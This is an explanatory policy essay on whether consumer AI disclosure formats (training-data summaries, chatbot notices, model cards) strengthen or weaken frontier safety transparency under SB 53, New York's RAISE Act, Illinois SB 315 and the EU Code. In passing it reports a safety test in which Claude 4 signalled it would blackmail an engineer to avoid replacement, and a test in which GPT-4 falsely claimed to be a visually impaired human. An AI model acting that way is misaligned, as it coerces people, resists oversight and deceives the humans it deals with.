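# Do consumer AI disclosure rules help or weaken frontier safety transparency?

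## The disclosure duties being compared

AI developers publish documents about their products partly because laws require it and partly because customers and researchers expect it. The older legal duties, called consumer duties here, serve users, rightsholders and people whose data developers used for training. For example, California requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data, and various laws require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Frontier duties are newer and apply to far fewer companies. They require developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and control the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage.

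Consumer and frontier disclosure duties have different readers and concern different harms, but they use some of the same document formats. SB 53, California's frontier law, lets a developer put its risk disclosures in a model card, a format researchers designed to describe ordinary machine-learning products. New York copied this provision. People disagree about how borrowing the format affects the disclosures.

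### Documents for users and customers

A training-data summary is a public description of the data used to train a model. California requires one under AB 2013, a 2024 law that applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, free or paid. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists exemptions for systems that serve security, aircraft operation or national defense. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) analyzes an earlier draft that covered all AI. It lists twelve items for developers to describe, including who owns the data sets, whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

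Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the bill's author, expected consumers to use the summaries to compare competing systems and to guard against a system's weak points. Publishers can also check them for signs that a developer copied their books, and the California Labor Federation wanted workers to be able to find out whether their personal information had been used in training. The harms at issue are copyright infringement, loss of privacy and biased output. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires a similar summary from providers of general-purpose models, mainly to benefit copyright holders.

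A chatbot notice is a much shorter statement telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, not a person. Laws such as Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, require the company that runs the chatbot to give this notice. Users can respond by trusting the chatbot less or leaving the conversation. The notice is meant to prevent deception and the emotional dependence that can grow out of it. California has since gone well beyond notices to protect children. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets an injured child sue.

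Model cards, which grew out of custom, are short standard documents describing a model's intended uses, performance and limits. They mainly serve customers and engineers deciding whether a model suits a task, and they address the harm of using a model where it works badly. Frontier developers now publish longer system cards with their releases, which include safety tests and can contain material that no customer needs to choose a product. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before its passage, cites the system card for Claude 4. In one experiment described in that card, researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model signaled that it would blackmail the engineer. According to the committee's analysis, cards vary so much in depth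 between developers that some models can look safer than others only because their cards differ.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses computing power and revenue to define the companies it covers. A foundation model is a model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. It counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. Those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers and have heavier duties.

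Catastrophic risk has a harm element and a conduct element, and a risk must meet both. The harm element is met if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The conduct is any of the following by the model:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
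- evading the control of its developer or user

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer's activity must contribute materially to the harm. Summaries sometimes fail to show that the law's requirements apply together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the kinds of conduct side by side as though any one of them were enough, which would make the law much broader than it is.

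Most of what consumer duties cover falls outside this definition, including copyright infringement and even biased hiring that affects many people. As the statute is worded, a long series of separate injuries to individual chatbot users would not qualify either, because the casualties must come from one incident. The two areas do overlap in a few places. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a human to solve a puzzle designed to block bots from a website. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. A consumer lawyer would see the harm that chatbot notices address, while the committee cited the test as an early sign of models evading human oversight.

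The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and regulators can add smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine frontier laws, bills and voluntary schemes, finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current US state law. Consumer harm and frontier risk are therefore less sharply separated in Europe than in the US.

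### Documents about catastrophic risk

A safety framework sets out a developer's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train, use or release, and what the developer will do if one is. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have one, which it calls a frontier AI framework. The likely readers are regulators, outside researchers and the developer's own employees. They can do more with a framework than a consumer can with a label, because the developer must comply with its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. An employee who sees the company skip a promised test can cite the framework, and the law protects certain safety staff who report a violation.

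The framework covers a developer's models in general, while the transparency report covers one model and is published when that model is released, or earlier. Every frontier developer must publish the report's basic part, which resembles a product description and includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A government official or a company about to build on the model could use those summaries to decide whether to ask harder questions. Developers can comply by including either part in a system card or model card.

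The European counterpart to the system card is the Safety and Security Model Report, which developers submit to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, write a report for each such model. Unlike a member of the public reading a system card, the AI Office can question the developer about the report.

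### How the frontier duties came about

California's first attempt went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety protocols before training began and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. It also required independent audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it that September. His message, which the Assembly committee reprints, argued that a law confined to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. (The phrase fits the worry about box-ticking nicely, but Newsom's complaint was about which models the bill covered.)

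Newsom then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The group argued for transparency partly by comparing frontier developers, who know more about their models than anyone outside does, to tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. They argue that this approach should mainly produce evidence for later policy, at a time when acting too early and acting too late both look risky. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, also co-led the working group, so this is a sympathetic account of the law's purpose.

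As SB 53 moved through the legislature, amendments weakened its provisions for checking developers' disclosures. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed assessments of internally used models from the public documents. Developers now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

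New York's RAISE Act was also narrowed, though later in the process. The legislature's June 2025 version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word, includes the same model-card permission, and lowers the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, calls some of its other provisions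 "a marked departure" from California's, and New York also has a dedicated office that can write rules.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which keeps an evaluation requirement that California and New York dropped. CSIS reports that SB 315 requires developers to have third parties evaluate their models, whereas California's SB 53 and New York's final RAISE Act only require them to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

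As of December 2026 these laws are at different stages:

- **California.** AB 2013 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*, a legislative tracker. SB 53 and SB 243 took effect the same month.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is already open for large frontier developers and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17.
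- **Illinois.** SB 315 starts in 2027, by the account of Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
- **European Union.** The duties on general-purpose models, including the training-data summary, have applied since August 2025. The AI Act as adopted set August 2026 as the start of both chatbot notices and the Commission's power to fine model developers.

The state laws also face federal pressure. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them.

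### Two claims about reuse

Template reuse means using forms, wording or documents made for consumer duties or model cards to meet or draft a frontier duty. A developer reuses a template when it puts its SB 53 summaries in a system card. Legislators reuse one when they build a report around the fields of a model card.

One claim about this practice is that existing forms make frontier transparency cheap and quick to adopt. Large developers already had staff writing cards and frameworks before any law required it, and SB 53's findings acknowledge that the major companies had made publishing frameworks an industry practice. A duty that fits those documents should cost developers little extra and be easier to pass. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while the modest ones, which mirror what companies already did, became law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a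 think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The opposing claim is that familiar disclosure forms encourage frontier developers to make routine statements that do not bear on catastrophic risk. If the risk summary is one more box alongside items such as supported languages, a developer can fill it with a sentence that applies equally to its last model and its next one. It can complete every required field without telling readers anything that could change a decision. SB 53 leaves room for this because, as the Assembly committee noted, the law prescribes no particular standards for what the disclosures must contain. In 2024, an industry coalition including the trade group TechNet made a related complaint about consumer disclosure, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that training-data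 summaries for low-risk systems would burden businesses for "little to no benefit to the public."

Both claims can be true, because one is about cost and speed and the other is about content. A developer might save weeks by reusing its card for the product description and still write a thin paragraph on biological weapons. The ease of reuse could even be why the paragraph is thin, if the easiest way to fill in a risk summary is to copy the previous one. But the developer could also use the time saved on routine fields for testing. Compliance costs and adoption dates help assess the first claim, while the second depends on what developers wrote, whether it was accurate, and whether anyone could have acted on it.

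## What the legal texts share and where they differ

A developer that already complies with AB 2013 will find SB 53's publication process familiar. Both laws require it to post a document on its own website by the time a product becomes available, post again after a substantial modification, and provide summaries instead of raw evidence. The required contents hardly overlap, however, because AB 2013 does not cover what a model can do and SB 53 does not require a developer to describe its training data.

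### Training-data summaries and chatbot notices

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, which contains AB 2013's disclosure duty, lists twelve items. They fall into four groups:

- where the data came from: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, the period of collection, and the dates of first use
- what the datasets contain: the number of data points, which can be a rough range, and their types
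- whose rights they may affect: whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- what the developer did with them: how they serve the system's purpose, any cleaning or modification, and any use of synthetic data

Six of the twelve items begin with "whether," so a developer can arguably answer most of those with a yes or no. The statute requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators chose that phrase over a stricter duty to describe each dataset because they recognized that a developer's selection of data might be proprietary. The firm doubts that one collective summary is enough. If a developer can simply list its sources, a publisher still can't tell which owner supplied which dataset.

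The EU leaves less to the developer's judgment. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a three-part form. The first part identifies the provider and the model and covers the types, size and languages of the training data. The size can be very approximate, since the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a factor of 10,000. The second part lists data sources, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, a large provider must name the top 10% of domains by content taken. The last part covers data processing, mainly how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

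The EU's form for training-data summaries has no field for dangerous capabilities. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, and a breach can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a developer could pay more for a poor training-data summary in Europe than for a missing safety framework in California.

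A frontier developer can reuse even less from chatbot notices, since they consist of a sentence or two shown to a user. California's older bot law, SB 1001, targets undisclosed bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote. Utah generally requires disclosure when a consumer asks whether they are dealing with AI, with stricter duties for some licensed professions. New York requires operators of AI companions to notify users at the start of use and every three hours after that. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. California's newer SB 243 requires a notice when a reasonable person would take a companion chatbot for a human, and adds a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. An earlier draft would have required the repeated reminders for all users, according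 to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Frameworks and reports under the frontier laws

Under California's SB 53, the framework must cover ten topics. Four concern decisions about a model: how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it reviews those assessments and mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to check its work. Three concern particular hazards: theft of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), critical safety incidents, and risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The other three are the use of recognized standards, updates to the framework, and internal governance.

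A developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law doesn't set, for example, a level of biological-weapons capability that should stop a release. The developer also writes its own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

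The transparency report has eleven fields, seven for general product information and four for summaries about risk. The model-card clause lets a developer put either part in a larger document, but a model card without a risk assessment does not satisfy the risk requirement. The clause could make the report less useful to readers, because a four-sentence risk summary deep inside a 200-page card would arguably meet SB 53's requirement to publish the information "clearly and conspicuously".

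The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides similar material between two chapters. Its Transparency chapter, which applies to providers of all general-purpose models, includes a Model Documentation Form that is probably the closest thing in law to a standard model card. The form covers release dates, architecture, inputs and outputs, licenses, intended uses, the training process, data, computing power and energy. Many fields have recommended lengths, such as 20 words for the architecture and 200 for intended uses. Checkboxes show which fields are for regulators and which are for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. Like the training-data template, the form has no field for dangerous capabilities or the results of safety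 tests.

According to the European Commission, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The framework it requires covers much of what SB 53's does but is more specific. Signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do, describe the mitigations each tier would require, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached.

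The EU model report goes further than a transparency report. As the European Commission sets out in the chapter, a signatory must:

- justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and name the conditions under which that justification would fail
- provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests
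- include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- attach available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why it used none
- describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months

Random samples make boilerplate much harder to use. A developer could copy last year's statement that a model stayed below its thresholds, and the statement might even be true, but it can't reuse last year's samples because they came from a different model. The samples also let the AI Office judge the quality of a test for itself, which a summary of results doesn't.

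### What is new in the frontier duties

A training-data summary describes what has already happened. A safety framework also commits the developer to future conduct on risk thresholds and safeguards, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for a broken commitment even if nobody was hurt. This gives the framework more force than any consumer disclosure, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because "we will consider appropriate safeguards" is much easier to comply with than "we will not release the model."

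SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance with a framework. It also has a broader ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The broader ban applies to all frontier developers and isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it appears to cover press releases and interviews. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Section 3111 has no comparable ban, though the Commission expects providers to complete the EU training-data summary accurately and in good faith. Even a strict accuracy rule would do little to prevent uninformative disclosures, because they are usually true.

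Large developers in California also file confidential summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. AB 2013 has no equivalent, since developers must post everything it requires them to disclose on their websites. Confidentiality makes sense for frontier risk because a detailed account of how a model evaded its controls could help someone repeat it, but it also means the public documents may omit the most worrying uses of a model.

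The penalty sections of SB 53 and New York's law cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has duties under both laws but does not face their civil penalties.

The texts also differ on when developers must update their reports. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It doesn't require a revised report if an unmodified model turns out to be more dangerous than its report suggested, although the developer would have to report a critical safety incident separately. Signatories of the EU Code must update a model's report whenever they have reasonable grounds to think that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. A serious incident or a better way of testing models could provide those grounds. Signatories must also update the reports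 for their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

The EU training-data summary has a six-month cycle too, but only new training data triggers it. Providers can use one summary for several models if its content would be identical for all of them. This is harmless because the models share the data that the summary describes. They may still differ in capabilities, which matters when reusing a risk assessment. The Code lets signatories rely on parts of earlier risk assessments, provided those parts are still appropriate.

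### Trade secrets and redactions

The EU training-data template protects trade secrets by limiting what providers have to disclose. For data licensed from rightsholders, a provider only has to say that it has such licenses and give the type of content. It must name large public datasets, defined as those that make up more than 3% of the public data of a given type, but it never has to reveal the exact mix. AB 2013 offers similar but cruder protection by requiring only a high-level summary. Section 3111 contains no redaction clause, so a developer that considers the source of a dataset secret can't redact it under that section.

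SB 53 lets developers decide which redactions to their published documents are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the law does not require them to send that version to the state, so an official who doubts a redaction would first have to ask for the original.

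This safeguard probably works better for frameworks than for transparency reports. A developer publishes its framework as a whole, so it has to explain any gap left by a deletion. The risk section of a transparency report consists of summaries, so a developer can leave out an awkward test without redacting anything. The ban on misleading statements would apply if the omission made the summary misleading, but an outsider would have little way of noticing.

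Under the EU Code, signatories give the AI Office their complete framework within five business days of confirming it and a complete model report by the time they place the model on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and first submits an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Signatories publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Unlike SB 53, the Code does not require them to explain those removals to readers, so the public is less likely to know that something is missing, even though the AI Office can read it.

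### How much the laws borrow from each other

Legislators have copied frontier laws from one another far more than they have copied consumer laws. New York's RAISE Act repeats SB 53's ten framework topics, seven general report fields and four risk summaries in the same order, along with its redaction rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, notes that New York's original version had no transparency report. The original did have a published safety protocol and an annual independent audit, but the amendments replaced the protocol and dropped the audit. Cooley adds that people in the industry often call transparency reports model cards, which suggests that companies readily treat the new document as a familiar one.

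New York copied most of California's text but changed some of it. The New York State Senate's version requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each framework topic, whereas California's omits "in detail" and uses the softer "approaches." A court could read New York's wording as a demand for more substance. New York also makes large developers file a statement identifying their main owners, pay a share of the regulator's costs, and agree on the schedule for internal-use summaries with the regulator instead of setting it themselves. The most important difference may be that the New York office can write rules that add reporting and publication requirements. If developers fill in the fields copied from California with empty statements, the office can ask for something more specific without waiting for a new statute.

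Illinois used the same model for SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill is formally named, repeats SB 53's wording in its opening definitions, including the definition of catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same core duties: a framework, transparency reports, incident reports and, as in New York, disclosure statements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states now share a "core regulatory template." Illinois copied that structure but strengthened it by requiring an outside audit.

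Developers can also reuse frontier documents between the EU and the US. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53 and the common features of companies' existing policies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* likewise advises companies to see whether their existing governance and documentation practices can meet RAISE's requirements.

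There is comparatively little evidence that SB 53 borrowed from consumer statutes. The definition of artificial intelligence in AB 2013, as reproduced by AGORA, opens with the same words as the definitions in SB 53 and SB 243, but this looks like stock language for California AI bills. The official digest of SB 53 begins by describing AB 2013 as existing law, so the drafters clearly knew about it, but they took none of its twelve disclosure items. Both statutes require website posting and summaries, but these are common in disclosure laws, so they are little evidence of where the drafters got them.

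The model-card clause is the only clear case of the frontier laws adopting an older disclosure format, and that format came from industry practice. So if reusing older formats is weakening frontier transparency, consumer statutes are probably not the main cause.

### SB 243 and its published safety protocol

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) protects chatbot users partly by making companies publish a safety document, which resembles a frontier duty. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express such thoughts, and the operator must publish its details online. From July 2027, operators must also send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention,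 which will post data from it.

SB 243 is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. An operator can't legally run its chatbot without a protocol, whereas a developer without a framework can be penalized under SB 53 but isn't barred from releasing its model. People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties. SB 243's annual reports also lead to public data, whereas the summaries on internal use under SB 53 are confidential.

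SB 243's protocol addresses one known harm, and the legislature chose a central safeguard, the crisis referral. Operators don't have to decide how dangerous a chatbot must become before they withdraw it, and the law has no specific ban on misleading statements about the protocol. A frontier framework has to address hazards that may not have appeared yet, which is why SB 53 lets developers set the thresholds and then holds them to those thresholds. An operator could reuse the layout of an SB 243 protocol in a frontier framework, but very little of the content would be useful.

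The bill also lost some of its checks before it passed. The published protocol was already in the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, and the enacted law kept it. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft also required regular audits by an independent third party and a count of how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. The enacted law requires neither, and operators instead count how often they referred users to a crisis service. A high count could mean that many users were in distress or that the system is good at detecting distress, and it doesn't show how often a chatbot made things worse. Readers would have learned more about failures from the count in the earlier draft.

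SB 243 and SB 53 passed in the same legislative session, and Newsom signed them two weeks apart. Apart from the AI definition, their wording has little in common, so the requirement to publish safety documents probably developed separately in each. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, introduced by Representative Daniel Didech, combines the two approaches by proposing a single "public safety and child protection plan" for frontier developers and large chatbot providers. According to its synopsis, they must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the plan. This is SB 53's phrasing, so a frontier law seems to have supplied the template for a consumer duty.

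### One release in California and the EU

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a new model in California and the EU on the same day. It has completed the EU training-data summary and the Code's Model Documentation Form, which can stand in for an ordinary model card. It still has to write the SB 53 transparency report, and wants to know how much of that report the two documents already cover.

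| SB 53 field | Model Documentation Form | EU training-data summary |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | No separate field | Yes, because the summary must appear there |
| Way for a person to contact the developer | No | Yes |
| Release date | Yes | Only the EU market date |
| Languages the model supports | No, only training-data languages | No, only training-data languages |
| Types of output | Yes | No, only types of training data |
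| Intended uses | Yes | No |
| Restrictions on use | Yes | No |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments | No | No |
| Results of those assessments | No | No |
| Extent of third-party involvement | No | No |
| Other steps taken under the framework | No | No |

The form covers four of the report's seven general fields, and the training-data summary covers two more. The count of four assumes that the developer describes the model's intended uses in the form, which also allows it to list only restricted uses. The seventh field, supported languages, needs a new line because a model's training data may include languages that it handles badly. Neither document covers any of the four fields on catastrophic risk. California's own training-data summary wouldn't cover them either, because none of AB 2013's twelve items concerns risk testing.

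The EU model report is a much better source for the summaries SB 53 requires. It contains the risk assessments and their results, and describes the outside evaluators' work and the mitigations. The developer would still have to check that the report covered SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, refer to the framework it published in California, and remove confidential material, but it would be summarizing real evidence about the model. A system card that already includes serious safety tests could serve the same purpose.

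The developer could also write only that it assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, that the model stayed below every threshold, that an outside evaluator took part in the biological tests, and that staff reviewed the safeguards before release. These statements address all four risk fields and, if true, don't obviously break any rule in SB 53. The attorney general could argue that they are not detailed enough to count as summaries, but the statute sets no minimum level of detail.

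## What research on mandatory disclosure predicts

Under SB 53, a developer can write four bland, true sentences about risk or publish something much more useful. Researchers have studied how lenders, food companies, polluters and employers used similar freedom under other disclosure laws. These researchers disagree about how often mandatory disclosure works, but they give many of the same reasons for why it fails.

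### Readers who can act

In *Full Disclosure*, a book from a Harvard project on transparency, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found them "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who needed it. In their account, a policy works when readers use the information in a decision they already have to make, such as where to eat, and the company notices the change in their choices and improves its product. If readers don't act or the company doesn't respond, the company spends money on disclosure and the product doesn't improve.

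A shorter policy brief, Fung, Graham and colleagues' *Transparency Policies* (2007), lists six conditions under which disclosure tends to work. Neither kind of AI duty clearly meets all of them:

| Condition | Consumer duties | Frontier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information contributes to the harm | Yes for undisclosed bots, partly for copyright | Yes, though developers may not know about some dangers either |
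| People agree on how to measure improvement | Only for simple facts | No, because developers set their own thresholds |
| It is practical to communicate the problem | Yes for chatbot notices, doubtful for training data | Yes for experts, hardly for the public |
| Readers are willing and able to choose better | Users can leave a chatbot, but few will compare datasets | Regulators and business customers may be |
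| Disclosers can reduce the risk | Yes, for example by licensing data | Partly, through safeguards or delayed releases |
| It is acceptable to protect some people better than others | Often | No |

The last condition is the most awkward for frontier laws. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded gasoline, which Congress could have labeled, leaving drivers to choose, but banned because it didn't want some communities to breathe more lead than others. Catastrophic risk is similar, since someone who buys only from careful developers is still exposed to a careless developer's model. On this test, disclosure alone is a poor way to control catastrophic risk. The brief recommends combining it with other regulation, and SB 53 does this to some extent by making developers comply with their own frameworks.

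### Inattentive consumers and expert readers

The best-known critics of mandatory disclosure are two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider 2010) describes it as a technique for protecting "the naïve in dealing with the sophisticated", such as a patient deciding whether to have cancer surgery. For disclosure to succeed, lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must assemble it and present it fairly, and people must read, understand and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think this rarely happens. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

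One harm of mandatory disclosure is that required information crowds out information readers need more. Disclosure can also protect the company. A court may strike down an oppressive contract term if the company hid it, but a formally correct notice can defeat the claim that the term was hidden, even if nobody read the notice.

Consumer AI duties fit this description fairly well, because a chatbot user is usually the naive party and the company is the sophisticated one. The readers of frontier documents are mostly regulators, researchers and rival labs, who read technical material for a living and can compare the same few developers' documents year after year. Studies of patients and borrowers may therefore be a poor guide to how these readers behave.

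Other scholars have qualified the critique in ways that support this objection. In *TMI?*, a review of the critics' later book, Bubb (2015) accepts that disclosure usually fails to turn ordinary people into careful decision-makers, but argues that it can also work by drawing their attention to something. Bubb cites a study in which calorie postings at Starbucks cut the calories in an average purchase by 6%, even though surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calorie counts. A chatbot notice could likewise work as a reminder. Bubb wants researchers to test disclosures case by case instead of presuming that they fail.

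Eric Orts, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that preparing a disclosure can make a company examine itself, even if few outsiders read the result. Orts also points to the reports that the largest US financial institutions must give the Federal Reserve. These reports resemble the EU model report much more closely than mortgage paperwork does.

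The objection answers only part of the critique, however. Experts still depend on what the developer chose to include, and the developer still has reasons to resist disclosure. Rival labs also have mixed motives, because a lab whose own risk summary is thin may not want to draw attention to another lab's.

### Toxic releases and restaurant grades

The Toxics Release Inventory, created in 1986, is a common example of a disclosure rule that changed behavior. It requires large US manufacturing plants to report each year how much of certain chemicals they release. Reported releases of over 300 chemicals have since fallen by more than 45%, according to *Regulating Pollution through Information Disclosure*, a research proposal on the program. But only plants covered by the rule report their releases, so we can't tell from the total how much releases would have fallen without the rule. The economist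 Linda Bui studied petroleum refineries and found that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not the only cause.

The inventory is too large and technical for most members of the public, so some state governments acted as intermediaries. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found that when states circulated the raw data for their plants, the total weight of chemicals released fell but the risk to health hardly changed. Plants may have cut heavy but less toxic releases first. AI developers could similarly improve whichever test score they publish without making a catastrophe much less likely. The figures are also uncertain because, as Fung and colleagues noted in 2007, nobody systematically audited them.

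Restaurant hygiene grades seemed a clearer success. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, and restaurants displayed an A, B or C in the window. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct. They treated the grades as a model for other disclosures, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once described the grades as an exception to the general failure of mandatory disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading after the study came out.

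Later research cast doubt on the health result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reported illnesses. Ho and colleagues found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. The outbreak appears to have come mainly from contamination at a single egg ranch, and cases were already falling by 1998. That year the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When they ran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades, they found a similar "effect" there.

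In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the county's grades might have had effects outside the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, disputed this too. Neither side has overturned the findings about inspection scores and customers, so the grades may well have changed what restaurants did, but it is in doubt whether fewer people got sick.

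Restaurant grading also had drawbacks that diners couldn't see from the card in the window. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A. In New York, a good score didn't meaningfully predict later cleanliness, and disputes over grades took up time that inspectors could have spent on worse hazards.

The Los Angeles cards cost little to post, but they relied on expensive county inspections, about 75,000 in 2003. SB 53 and AB 2013 also require simple public documents but provide for no comparable inspections.

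### Compliance for show

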